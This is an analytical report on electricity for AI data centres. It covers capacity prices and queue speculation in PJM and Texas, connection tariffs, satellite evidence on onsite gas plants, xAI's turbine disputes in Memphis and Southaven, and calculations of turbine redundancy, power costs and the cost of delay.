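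When the IEA wrote its report, PJM's two latest auctions had cleared at the highest price the rules allowed. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, identified expected data centre demand as a key contributor to those prices.

Long connection queues for new power plants also contributed to the high prices, as did a change in how PJM credits generators for reliability, which made part of the gas fleet count for less capacity than before. The monitor also found that PJM had introduced its new market design before testing it fully, and that results were too sensitive to modelling assumptions. PJM has since tightened its price limits and revised some of its cost assumptions.

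The auction price is also weak evidence that the requests are real, because it depends partly on them. PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, and the IEA warns that the forecast may include duplicate and speculative data centres. A duplicate in the forecast raises the price just as a real project would, and households pay the difference. PJM's latest forecast lowered expected demand for 2026 but raised it for later years. Developers may be running late, but forecasts that keep moving demand into the future would also be a sign of speculative requests.

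### Forward prices in Texas

Texas has no capacity auctions. Generators earn money by selling electricity, and prices can rise very high when supply is tight. Traders who expected data centres to cause shortages would therefore pay more now for power delivered in later years. On 5 March 2026, forward prices at ERCOT's North hub varied by season but were fairly flat through 2030.

The IEA thinks traders expected supply to keep pace with demand. Texas is adding solar, wind and batteries quickly, and much of the requested load may never appear. Expected gas prices also strongly affect the forward price, since gas plants often set the price of electricity. Traders may also have expected new state rules on large connections to slow demand growth.

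Flat prices do not rule out an effect from data centres. For example, expectations of cheaper gas could offset expectations of higher demand. Few people trade power for delivery four years ahead, so a small number of deals can set the price, and buyers may pay extra for certainty. Traders also may not have known about the jump past 410 GW, which RTO Insider reported four weeks after the IEA took its prices.

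The results from Texas and PJM are compatible because PJM's auctions have to cover the demand in an official forecast, while traders in Texas can discount requests they don't find credible. The Texas price is therefore somewhat better evidence of how informed people judge the queue, and in March traders were not pricing in a shortage.

From 2019 to 2024, US states with faster growth in electricity demand generally did not have larger increases in retail electricity prices. However, state averages could miss increases around a cluster of data centres, and the data end before most of the growth in the Texas queue.

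### Queue reforms and large-user tariffs

Many grid operators used to study requests in the order they arrived, which rewarded developers for applying early with unfinished plans. A project now moves ahead under "first ready, first connected" rules when it meets set conditions, such as control of its site. Operators are also setting deadlines, asking for larger deposits and offering non-firm connections. Some give priority to projects that avoid congested parts of the network. Under "use it or lose it" rules, developers lose capacity they have reserved but not used.

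Tariffs can add to the cost of holding capacity. If a utility required customers to pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve, a developer that reserved 500 MW and used 200 MW would pay for 400 MW. An exit fee would stop it from avoiding the charge by leaving. Virginia's regulators have approved a rate class, effective January 2027, with minimum charges, exit fees and long-term commitments. It covers users above 25 MW with load factors above 75%, which includes most large data centres.

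These charges also protect other customers. If a utility builds a substation for a data centre that never opens, the minimum payments and exit fee can cover some of the cost. Hydro-Québec has proposed a simpler approach, charging data centres above 5 MW about double the rate large users pay now. Several technology companies have signed a voluntary, non-binding pledge with the US government to limit their effect on other customers' bills, for example by paying for network upgrades.

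BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a November review of connection policies and related issues in 17 markets, concludes that most of the policies are too new to judge. The review, commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, also rates each policy on whether it leads to cleaner power. The table summarises its findings on connections.

| Policy | How it works | Example | Evidence so far |
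|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness tests | Applicants must meet basic conditions to enter or stay in the queue | Common in most markets | Little evidence of faster connections |
| Financial commitments | Applicants pay fees or deposits, or accept minimum bills | Ohio | Strongest evidence; one utility's pipeline fell by more than half |
| Competitive selection | Authorities rank applicants for scarce capacity | Singapore, Spain, Germany | Still emerging, with very different criteria |
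| Batch studies | The operator studies many requests together | Texas | None yet |
| Bring your own generation | Users add new generation to offset their load | Ireland | Can speed up access; effect on emissions depends on the rules |

The competitive processes differ mainly in their selection criteria. Singapore favours projects that serve its national strategy, Spain ranks them by sustainability, and Germany's grid operators give more weight to technical readiness. None of the three considers how much an applicant would pay, though the French utility EDF does when it offers sites by tender.

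In its work plan for 2025 and 2026, the IEA promised a special report on AI and energy security that would cover connection processes, permitting, grid expansion and new kinds of supply contract. It has since published *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, which is probably that report.

### Ohio's tariff

In the clearest result from BloombergNEF's review, Ohio Power's pipeline of requested demand fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility introduced a tariff for large users. This drop is better evidence of speculation than the size of any queue, because it shows what developers did once they had to commit money.

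The drop in Ohio's queue doesn't show that the remaining 13 GW will all be built, or that those projects got connected sooner. Some of the developers who left may have had real plans and moved them to another utility, whose queue would then have grown. Deposits also favour companies with plenty of cash. A hyperscaler can afford to hold places at several sites, while a smaller developer with one good project may have to drop out.

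If Texas lost the same share of requests as Ohio did, its queue would still hold up to 190 GW, more than twice the state's record peak demand. This comparison is rough because the two queues may contain very different projects. The calculations on cost and memory chips suggest that the Texas queue has a larger speculative share than Ohio's had, that a tariff like Ohio's would leave many weak projects in place, or both.

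### Batch Zero in Texas

In Texas, ERCOT will study large users in groups and divide the available capacity among them, starting with a group called Batch Zero. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes the rules, which ERCOT's board adopted on 2 June and the state regulator approved on 18 June. Certain projects that completed earlier studies count as "base load", so the new study can treat them as part of the existing system. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first US system operator to allocate capacity to large users this way.

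Studying projects together should reduce the work repeated when one drops out. It won't show which projects are real, so the result depends on which ones get into the batch. CenterPoint said in July that 14 GW of its requests would probably qualify.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre request in the state's queue. Developers that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Within a week, several operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had accepted the governor's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). An audit of ownership could expose duplicate requests within Texas, but it would miss a company's requests in other states.

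### Requiring users to bring generation

Queue reforms can remove weak applications but don't add electricity, so some authorities require large users to provide new generation. Ireland increasingly expects new data centres to provide capacity at or near their sites, and developers must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. BloombergNEF expects the Irish rules to encourage investment in gas plants as well, since wind and solar can't guarantee supply at every hour.

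Many US regions have no such renewable requirement, so a developer can get connected sooner by paying for a new gas plant on the grid. The plant adds supply for everyone if it runs when demand is highest. If a data centre instead takes over the output of an existing plant, other customers lose that supply and may face higher prices.

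## Satellite images: how much onsite gas power is being built

A developer facing years in a connection queue can build its own power plant instead. Nearly all of these planned plants burn natural gas, and most are in the United States. Spencer and colleagues at the IEA checked 63 of them against satellite images. In February 2026, construction had not started on three-quarters of their capacity.

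### Forms of onsite generation

Developers use onsite power in several ways, which differ mainly in how long the plant will be the main supply:

- The plant can be the only source of electricity. In May 2026 this was true of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI.
- In a hybrid, the data centre has a grid connection and uses its own generators and batteries to supply the rest.
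- Under a "bridge to power", generators run the site until the grid connection arrives. The owner then keeps them for backup or uses them to support the grid.
- A developer can also put the data centre beside an existing power plant. This saves time but adds no generating capacity.

Lists of planned capacity count a plant that will become backup after two years the same as one of the same size that will run for twenty. They are therefore a poor guide to how much gas the plants will burn.

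### The machines

Most developers choose aeroderivative turbines or large reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders to drive pistons. Both start quickly and come in small units that a developer can add one at a time. Where rules on noise and air pollution are strict, some developers use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction without burning it.

Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of one turbine to make steam for another, are the most efficient gas plants, but the turbine shortage has made them hard to get. Developers have instead taken what is available, including generators on trailers and refurbished industrial turbines. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by the data firm Cleanview, Thomas found that Caterpillar had the largest share of the projects Cleanview tracks, at 33%, while the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy had 14%.

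Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. If onsite power cost $100 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, running all year would cost about $0.9 million more per megawatt. Much of the revenue goes towards chips, but the owner has to pay for those even if they sit idle for lack of electricity. Buying an inefficient generator can therefore make sense if it lets the site open a year earlier.

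### What the satellite images showed

The 63 plants have a combined capacity of 50 GW. The IEA sorted them by visible progress in February 2025 and again in February 2026. The gigawatts in this table are calculated from the percentages, which are rounded and don't add up to exactly 100.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | Nearly 90% (about 45 GW) | 75% (about 38 GW) |
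| Site preparation | 1% (0.5 GW) | 10% (5 GW) |
| Structures visible | 6% (3 GW) | 11% (5.5 GW) |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% (2.5 GW) | About 5% (2.5 GW) |

Although these plants are meant to be built quickly, completed capacity barely changed during the year. Builders did start work on roughly 7 GW, which is fairly quick if the IEA's plants are as new as the projects on Thomas's list, 92% of which date from 2025 or later. In that case, many of the plants had not even been proposed when the first images were taken.

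The sample probably makes the pipeline look more advanced than it is. The IEA could track only 50 GW of the more than 75 GW planned, and a plant without a known site is hard to find in satellite images. If construction had not started on any of the other 25 GW, the share of the pipeline not started would be about 83%.

Trailer-mounted turbines are a problem for this method because they can turn an empty lot into a working power plant within weeks. Between August and December 2025, xAI installed at least 495 MW of them at Southaven, Mississippi, according to a lawsuit against the company. That is about 1% of the IEA's sample, but the completed share did not rise. The study may have left out temporary turbines, or rounding may have hidden the change.

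### What images miss

Satellite images of a cleared field can't show whether the developer has permission to burn gas there or whether a bank has agreed to lend the money. They also can't show when the turbines will arrive, and a finished turbine hall may be empty.

Thomas describes two projects that show how much this matters. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW plant for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are planning there. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages, seven of which depend on that plant.

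Satellite images can also understate progress. Thomas combined them with permits and company filings for 59 US data centres with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation. Only 1.2% of that capacity was under construction and 2.2% was operating, but another 36% already had permits. In satellite images, much of that 36% would look the same as the 60% that had only been announced or was in early planning.

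### Reconciling the pipeline totals

The IEA's April report gives several totals for onsite gas capacity, most of which are consistent with each other. It lists 5.6 GW under construction, more than 70 GW in development and a further 21 GW proposed. The first two add up to the "more than 75 GW" from which the IEA took its satellite sample. The proposed plants bring the total to about 97 GW.

The report also gives a figure of over 100 GW worldwide, apparently from a later release of the same Global Energy Monitor database. About 13 GW of this is outside the United States, leaving roughly 90 GW inside it. That is consistent with Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world for new gas* (2026), which found 252 GW of gas plants of all kinds in development in the United States in January, with more than a third intended for onsite power at data centres.

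In June, Kauf put the US pipeline at 47 GW, about half the April total. She does not explain the difference. Cancellations are an unlikely reason, since other counts were rising, but she may have used an older list or a stricter test for including projects.

Turbine orders suggest that only a small part of the pipeline was moving ahead in 2025. US buyers ordered roughly 5.4 GW of turbines that year to power data centres directly, which is close to the 5.6 GW under construction and about 6% of the 97 GW pipeline.

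Turbine orders may match construction partly by chance, because the two don't cover the same equipment. The orders leave out reciprocating engines and fuel cells, and a data centre that rents its turbines may not appear as the buyer. Developers also have time to order machines for plants due in 2029 or 2030. But a developer that has not ordered a machine can still abandon its plan at little cost.

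### Counts since April

Newer counts are mostly higher, but they disagree widely about how much is under construction.

| Source of the count | Date | Area | Planned | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | World | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW |
| IEA | April 2026 | World | Over 100 GW | 5.6 GW |
| Kauf | June 2026 | United States | 47 GW | – |
| Thomas | Mid-2026 | United States | About 90 GW | About 1 GW |
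| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | United States | 126 GW | – |
| Martos | August 2026 | United States | 189 GW | 16.9 GW |

The March figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), which also put operating capacity at just 2 GW worldwide. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives the August total from BloombergNEF.

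The largest count is from Martos (2026), who manages the gas plant database at Global Energy Monitor. She found that capacity planned for data centres had nearly doubled in six months. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition. In January the organisation described onsite plants as producing power at the facility, independently of the public grid. The August count covers any plant built mainly to serve data centres, even if it is not behind the meter (on the customer's side of the utility's meter). Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) described all 189 GW as onsite, but some of that capacity is probably not.

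Reciprocating engines account for 45 GW of the August total, more than three times as much as six months earlier. Developers are choosing them to avoid the wait for turbines, so turbine orders are becoming a less complete check on what developers are building.

More than half of the data centre projects in Martos's count have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. About 30% of proposed US gas plants have reached operation, according to a figure from Thomas that Human Progress quotes. At that rate, 189 GW of proposals would yield about 57 GW of working plants. But the rate comes from a period when turbines were easier to buy and utilities built many of the plants, so it may be too high for this group.

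Thomas's forecast is more cautious. He expects about 3 GW to be operating in the United States by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Reaching 13 GW would require every project with a signed tenant to finish on time.

### Memphis: from turbines to a grid connection

The IEA's main example of onsite power is Colossus 1, which xAI built in a former appliance factory in Memphis. Utilities had indicated that a full power supply would take years. Mobile generators began to arrive in June 2024, and the first group of AI chips was running by September. xAI eventually installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines.

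On 1 May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had 150 MW of batteries for backup, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The chamber, a business group that supports the project, said that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation opened that autumn, and that they would then serve only as backup.

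Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates from satellite images that 12 turbines, with a sizeable combined capacity of about 198 MW, remained in May 2026. By then the site appeared to have 300 MW of grid power. Most of the turbines had therefore served their purpose of supplying power until the grid connection arrived, and had been removed.

The company had begun without air permits. According to Fortune (2025), local officials said an exemption let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days, but a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, said no such exemption existed for turbines.

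They also disagreed about how many turbines were running. In January 2025 xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The law centre photographed 35 from the air in April, and the mayor of Memphis said only 15 of them were in use. An ordinary photograph could not have settled the question, but the centre then took thermal images, which detect heat, and found more than 30 running. This account comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, and the centre has an interest in the result because it is a party to the dispute.

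In July 2025 the county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines. The law centre appealed, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live issue to decide.

### Southaven: a larger plant across the state line

By then the dispute had moved to Mississippi, where xAI powers Colossus 2 from a former power station site in Southaven, just over the border from Memphis. The state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines there didn't need air permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year.

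The number of turbines rose quickly, and satellite images gave an earlier indication of this than the official count.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | Cleanview's timeline |
| Spring 2026 | 46 | – | State regulator's count |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview's satellite images |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulator's count |

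By July, the plant had more than four times the capacity that the IEA gives for the original turbines in Memphis, according to figures in Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The regulator had also approved 41 permanent generators in March, with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May.

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. It says the 27 turbines in its complaint could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. It wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Residents have also complained about noise, which Gaffney compares to a plane constantly taking off.

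The evidence that the turbines cause harm is less complete than the evidence that they are there. The 1,700 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit. The law centre cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after Colossus 1 opened, with higher peaks in late 2024, but a before-and-after comparison can also reflect changes in weather and traffic. The law centre's own study of fine particles from the planned Southaven plant estimated the health damage at tens of millions of dollars.

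xAI says it relied on the state's advice, and told the court in May that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The US Justice Department supported the company, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused the department's request to end the case on 19 October, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

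On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request. She found that the state had given the company fair notice of its position, but that the court did not have to follow that position. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The case continues, and she has not yet decided on penalties. If other courts agree with her, developers will find it much harder to use trailers to avoid the wait for an air permit, and bridge power will take longer to bring online.

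### Emissions if every plant is built

BloombergNEF estimates that US onsite gas plants would emit 345 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year if developers built every one they have announced. Day and Chediak estimated 318 million tonnes of CO2 from 99 proposed plants totalling 126 GW. They assumed that the plants would run at 60% of capacity and burn as much fuel as a typical single-cycle generator, which doesn't reuse its exhaust heat.

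The two results seem to conflict when given as percentages. Day and Chediak say the plants could raise US power-sector emissions by about 20%, while BloombergNEF says 10%. But BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes would be 23% of the 1,485 million tonnes the sector emitted in 2025, so its 10% probably subtracts what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centres.

Neither estimate is a forecast. At 60% use, 126 GW would generate about 660 TWh a year, more than the 485 TWh that data centres worldwide used in 2025. By the same method, the roughly 2 GW operating in mid-2026 would emit about 5 million tonnes a year, or 0.3% of the US power sector's emissions.

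A few very large projects could change that. Amazon and Microsoft are each backing a site in west Texas with its own gas plant, and together the two plants could generate more than 10 GW. According to regulatory filings, they could emit a combined total of up to 45 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. That is close to what Day and Chediak's method gives for plants running at full power all year, so actual emissions would probably be lower.

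BloombergNEF is more concerned about how long the plants will run. Many are supposed to be temporary, but once a developer has paid for a plant, it may be cheaper to keep using it than to buy from the grid. At the gas price and turbine efficiency the IEA assumes for the United States, fuel costs about $34 per megawatt-hour, while grid electricity for large industrial users costs about $60 even in some of the cheapest states. Maintenance costs would narrow this gap.

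The argument is weaker for rented turbines, since a data centre's owner can stop renting them once the site is connected to the grid. xAI has rented many of its turbines, but its parent company, SpaceX, agreed in April to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. xAI has also ordered five large turbines with a combined capacity of 1.9 GW, which would be hard to justify as a short-term supply until a grid connection is ready.

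## Engineering calculation: the reliability and cost of onsite gas

A single gas turbine falls far short of the usual data centre target of 99.999% uptime (five minutes of interruption a year), let alone the 99.9999% (half a minute) that some operators aim for. According to operating data cited by Spencer and colleagues, a turbine's availability (the share of the year in which it can run when needed) is usually between 85% and 95%. Breakdowns and maintenance therefore stop a turbine for about 18 to 55 days a year.

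An onsite plant therefore needs spare turbines. The IEA calculates that a data centre with a load of 1 GW would need roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbine capacity, or more.

Data centres on the grid can achieve high reliability more easily. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), reports that the US grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time over the last ten years. That leaves about six hours of outages a year. If a site's backup generators failed in 1% of those outages, it would lose power for about four minutes a year. The grid also has spare power plants, but millions of customers share their cost.

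### Counting the spares

The IEA gives its result without the formula behind it, but the standard one for independent failures comes close. Suppose a site needs $m$ turbines to carry its full load and installs $n$, each with availability $a$. The site is short of power whenever fewer than $m$ turbines can run, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that:

$$P(\text{shortfall}) = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{k}\, a^{k} (1-a)^{n-k}$$

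Here $k$ is the number of turbines able to run. Multiplying the probability by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives the expected shortfall.

A 1 GW load needs ten 100 MW turbines. If the owner installs exactly ten, each available 95% of the time, all ten can run at once only 60% of the time (0.95^10), so the site is short of power for the other 40% of the year. The table shows how quickly spare turbines reduce that share.

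| 100 MW turbines installed | Capacity | Yearly shortfall at 95% availability | Yearly shortfall at 85% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 3,515 hours | 7,035 hours |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 171 hours | 2,314 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 225 minutes | 409 hours |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes | 49 hours |
| 18 | 1.8 GW | 2 seconds | 269 minutes |
| 20 | 2.0 GW | – | 20 minutes |
| 22 | 2.2 GW | – | 1 minute |

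At 95% availability, the site needs 16 turbines to meet the five-minute target, and their combined capacity of 1.6 GW is within the IEA's range. At 85%, 21 turbines just miss the target, so the site needs 22, or 38% more capacity. With a looser target of about four hours a year, it needs 14 turbines at 95% availability and 18 at 85%, an increase of 29%. Both increases are consistent with the IEA's finding that the lower availability adds 25% to 45% to the capacity needed.

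However, the capacity needed at 85% is well above the IEA's range of 1.3 to 1.7 GW. That range seems to apply to reliable turbines, or to sites that accept a few hours of shortfall from the turbines and cover it another way.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* describes a simpler rule that many engineers use for spares. Under "N+1", a site has one more generator than it needs, in case one fails, and under "N+1+1" it has another to cover for one under maintenance. For a site that needs ten 100 MW turbines, each with 95% availability, the formula gives 893 hours of shortfall a year under the first rule and 171 under the second, so a data centre would need other backup in either case.

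The formula overstates the risk of a shortfall in some ways. It counts a shortfall even when nine of the ten necessary turbines are running and the site could stay open by pausing a tenth of its work. It also assumes that the site always draws its full 1 GW and that maintenance happens at random, although an owner can service turbines one at a time in weeks when the load is low.

Because a repair can take hours, an average of three minutes a year could come from one ten-hour shortfall every two centuries rather than a three-minute interruption every year.

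### Smaller turbines

A 1 GW site loses almost a third of the power it needs if a 300 MW turbine fails, but only 5% if a 50 MW turbine fails. The share of turbines available at any time is also more predictable when a plant has many small ones. The IEA therefore finds that smaller turbines need less spare capacity.

They also cost more per kilowatt. The next table applies the formula to the four turbine sizes for which the IEA gives capital costs, assuming 95% availability and a limit of five minutes a year.

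| Turbine size | Turbines needed | Capacity | Cost per kW | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 28 | 1.4 GW | $2,500 | $3.5 billion |
| 100 MW | 16 | 1.6 GW | $2,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 200 MW | 10 | 2.0 GW | $1,650 | $3.3 billion |
| 300 MW | 9 | 2.7 GW | $1,450 | $3.9 billion |

The largest turbines need almost twice the capacity of the smallest, but the total cost varies by only about a fifth. The saving in spares from choosing 50 MW units instead of 100 MW ones is smaller than the extra cost per kilowatt. (At 85% availability, the four sizes need between 29% and 40% more capacity than at 95%, again within the IEA's range.)

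Pandey and colleagues give lower prices for small turbines. They estimate that aeroderivative turbines, which mostly come in packages of 30 to 60 MW, cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed. At those prices, 1.4 GW would cost $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion, and the smaller turbines would be the cheapest choice. Their figures date from December 2025, and turbine prices have risen since.

Very small units create a different problem because there are so many to maintain. By Pandey and colleagues' count, a 2 GW plant made up of 5 MW engines would have about 500 of them. If each needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, the plant's staff would carry out more than 2,000 services a year.

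### When everything fails together

The binomial formula applies only if the turbines fail independently. They don't if they share a gas pipeline, because an interruption in supply stops every turbine at once, whether the site has 16 or 30. One hour without gas every ten years averages six minutes a year, which is more downtime than 99.999% availability allows.

Hot weather also reduces the output of all the turbines at once, though Pandey and colleagues note that reciprocating engines often lose less. A plant with enough spare turbines in winter may therefore have too few during a heatwave, when the data centre needs the most power for cooling. A design fault could similarly affect every turbine at a site that had bought only one model.

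The IEA gives two remedies for a pipeline failure: turbines that can burn either gas or liquid fuel, with liquid fuel stored onsite, and separate diesel generators. If the diesel generators can power the whole site, they could also cover turbine breakdowns, so the owner would need fewer spare turbines.

For example, 12 turbines of 100 MW at 95% availability would leave a steady 1 GW load short for 171 hours a year. Most of those shortfalls would be only 100 MW, so diesel generators would have to supply just 0.2% of the site's electricity. A site therefore needs the overbuild of 30% to 70% only if it relies on turbines alone for reliability. With full diesel backup, it could build less turbine capacity, though it would have to pay for the diesel generators.

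### The cost per megawatt-hour

The levelised cost of electricity is a plant's lifetime costs divided by its lifetime output, both discounted. The IEA assumes turbines that are 40% efficient, a 7% cost of capital, a 70% load factor and US gas at about $4 per million British thermal units (Btu). It allows $20 per kilowatt a year for operation and maintenance. With 1.6 GW of 100 MW turbines and an assumed life of 20 years, the calculation has four steps:

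1. A 1 GW peak load at a 70% load factor uses 6.13 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.
2. The turbines cost $3.2 billion. Repaying that over 20 years at 7% takes $302 million a year, or $49 per MWh.
3. Operation and maintenance cost $32 million a year, or $5 per MWh.
4. One MWh is equal to 3.412 million Btu. At 40% efficiency the turbines burn 8.53 million Btu to produce it, which costs $34.

The total cost is about $89 per MWh, including roughly $20 for the six spare turbines. Without any spares it would be about $68, still above the $60 that large industrial users pay for grid electricity in states with cheap power, such as Louisiana and Texas.

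At 85% availability, this calculation gives a much lower cost than the IEA's $180 to $220. Raising the capacity to 2.2 GW brings the simple total to $109, and the other turbine sizes give up to $126.

The IEA does not state how long it assumes the turbines will last, and a short life could explain the difference. With 2.2 GW of 100 MW turbines, the owner would have to recover the whole cost in five to seven years to reach $180 to $220. That period would be reasonable for a plant meant to run only until the site gets a grid connection, but not for one that will power the site for decades. The IEA may also have included costs that are missing from its list of assumptions.

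The gap is similar in Europe, where gas averaged around $12 in 2025. The IEA puts the cost of onsite power there at $190 to $300 per MWh, while industrial users in the European Union pay $150 on average. The simple calculation gives $157 at 95% availability and $177 at 85%.

Onsite gas costs more than grid power in both places, as the IEA concludes, but how much more depends heavily on the missing assumption. In the cheapest US states, the extra cost is about $29 per MWh by the simple calculation with good turbines, and $120 to $160 by the IEA's figures with poor ones. In Europe, onsite gas in 2025 may have been only slightly more expensive than the grid. If so, high gas prices explain less than the IEA suggests about why nearly all the planned plants are in the United States.

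### Gas prices after the Middle East conflict

Each extra dollar per million Btu in the gas price adds $8.53 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, or about $52 million a year for a 1 GW data centre. This makes the plants' costs sensitive to events like the conflict that began on 28 February 2026 and disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG) through the Strait of Hormuz.

American gas did not become more expensive as a result. In November, the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a forecast from the US government's energy statistics agency, put the average price at Henry Hub, the main US benchmark, at $3.37 for 2026 and $2.88 for 2027. In February, before the war and just after a severe winter storm, the EIA had expected about $4.30 and almost $4.40 for those years. It attributes the expected fall in 2027 mainly to US production growing faster than domestic demand and exports combined.

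The price at the Dutch Title Transfer Facility (TTF), Europe's main gas benchmark, rose from an average of $11.27 in February to $28.51 in October. The next table shows how different gas prices would affect the plant with 1.6 GW of turbines.

| Gas price | Dollars per million Btu | Fuel cost per MWh | Total cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2027 forecast | 2.88 | $25 | $79 |
| United States, IEA's assumption | 4.00 | $34 | $89 |
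| Europe, 2025 average | 12.00 | $102 | $157 |
| Europe, second quarter of 2026 | 16.00 | $137 | $191 |
| Europe, October 2026 | 28.51 | $243 | $298 |

The second-quarter price comes from the IEA. October was an extreme month, and gas for a plant that had run since the spring would have cost much less on average. The TTF price averaged $17.30 from March to August, according to the Italian energy site RiEnergia. At that price, the total would be about $202.

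Grid electricity also became more expensive in Europe. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reported that average spot prices in the European Union rose by more than 30% in the second quarter from a year earlier, while US wholesale prices were broadly stable. If an industrial user's full price of $150 had risen by 30%, it would have reached $195, about the same as onsite gas in that quarter. Most bills probably rose less, since they include network charges and many users buy at prices fixed in advance.

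A European data centre with its own gas plant would have had no such protection unless it had also fixed its gas price. In October, its fuel alone would have cost more than the average industrial user paid for delivered electricity before the war.

### What a year's delay costs

Developers accept that onsite power is expensive. Pandey and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about it, write that it often costs much more than grid power, but they argue that waiting for a grid connection costs even more.

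One test of this is the cost of leaving a site idle. At the IEA's $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a 1 GW site would cost $40 billion to $50 billion, including its computers. At a 7% cost of capital, a year of delay would cost $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion in financing alone. Spreading that cost over 20 years of electricity use, as with the cost of the turbines, would add $43 to $54 per MWh for each year of delay.

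By the simple calculation, onsite gas costs $29 more than the cheapest grid power, so it pays for itself if it opens the site six to eight months sooner. By the IEA's figures for poor turbines, it has to open the site two to four years sooner. Onsite gas could still save that much time if the turbines arrive quickly, because a grid connection can take five to ten years in slow places. Where the grid could connect the site within two years, waiting would be the better choice by the IEA's figures.

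This comparison assumes that the developer has already paid for everything. Most of the money goes on computers, and a developer who knows that power will be late can order them later. If only a fifth of the budget had been spent when the delay began, each year of delay would add about $9 to $11 per MWh, and onsite gas would have to save around three years of waiting even by the simple calculation. The financing argument is therefore strongest for companies that have already bought their chips and have no power for them.

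Lost sales are the other cost of waiting. Pandey and colleagues give the same revenue estimate as Thomas, $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, and write that opening a 400 MW data centre six months earlier is worth billions. At their rate, the extra six months would bring in $2 billion to $2.4 billion of revenue. The profit would be much smaller, and some of the sales may be postponed rather than lost.

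Such estimates are easy to exaggerate. Tom's Hardware suggests that xAI could have made $3 billion to $4 billion by starting its first Memphis data centre on turbines in July 2024 instead of waiting for a 150 MW substation in November. That is what a gigawatt would earn in four months. At the same rate, 150 MW would earn about $500 million to $600 million.

Even at $220 per MWh, the top of the IEA's range for the United States, power for a 1 GW site would cost about $1.35 billion a year, or 11% to 13% of the revenue that Pandey and colleagues expect.

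### Speed may favour solar power over gas

In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to combine cost and delay. They modelled AI training sites across the continental United States hour by hour, comparing four sources of power: the grid, onsite gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs of solar panels with batteries. Every design had to meet the same load at equivalent reliability. They then added the value of the computing lost during construction to the cost of each unit of electricity.

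One of the solar designs supplies direct current from the panels to the servers, which avoids the cost and losses of converting it to alternating current and back. This design was rarely the cheapest when the calculation left out delay, but it had the lowest cost in 85% of locations when delay was included.

The solar design comes out ahead even though its electricity costs more than gas power. Newkirk and colleagues found that using direct current instead of alternating current saved 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Those figures imply an average cost of about $410 per MWh for the direct-current version, more than four times the simple estimate for gas. The result therefore supports the developers' claim that speed matters more than the price of power, but it undermines the assumption that gas is the fastest choice.

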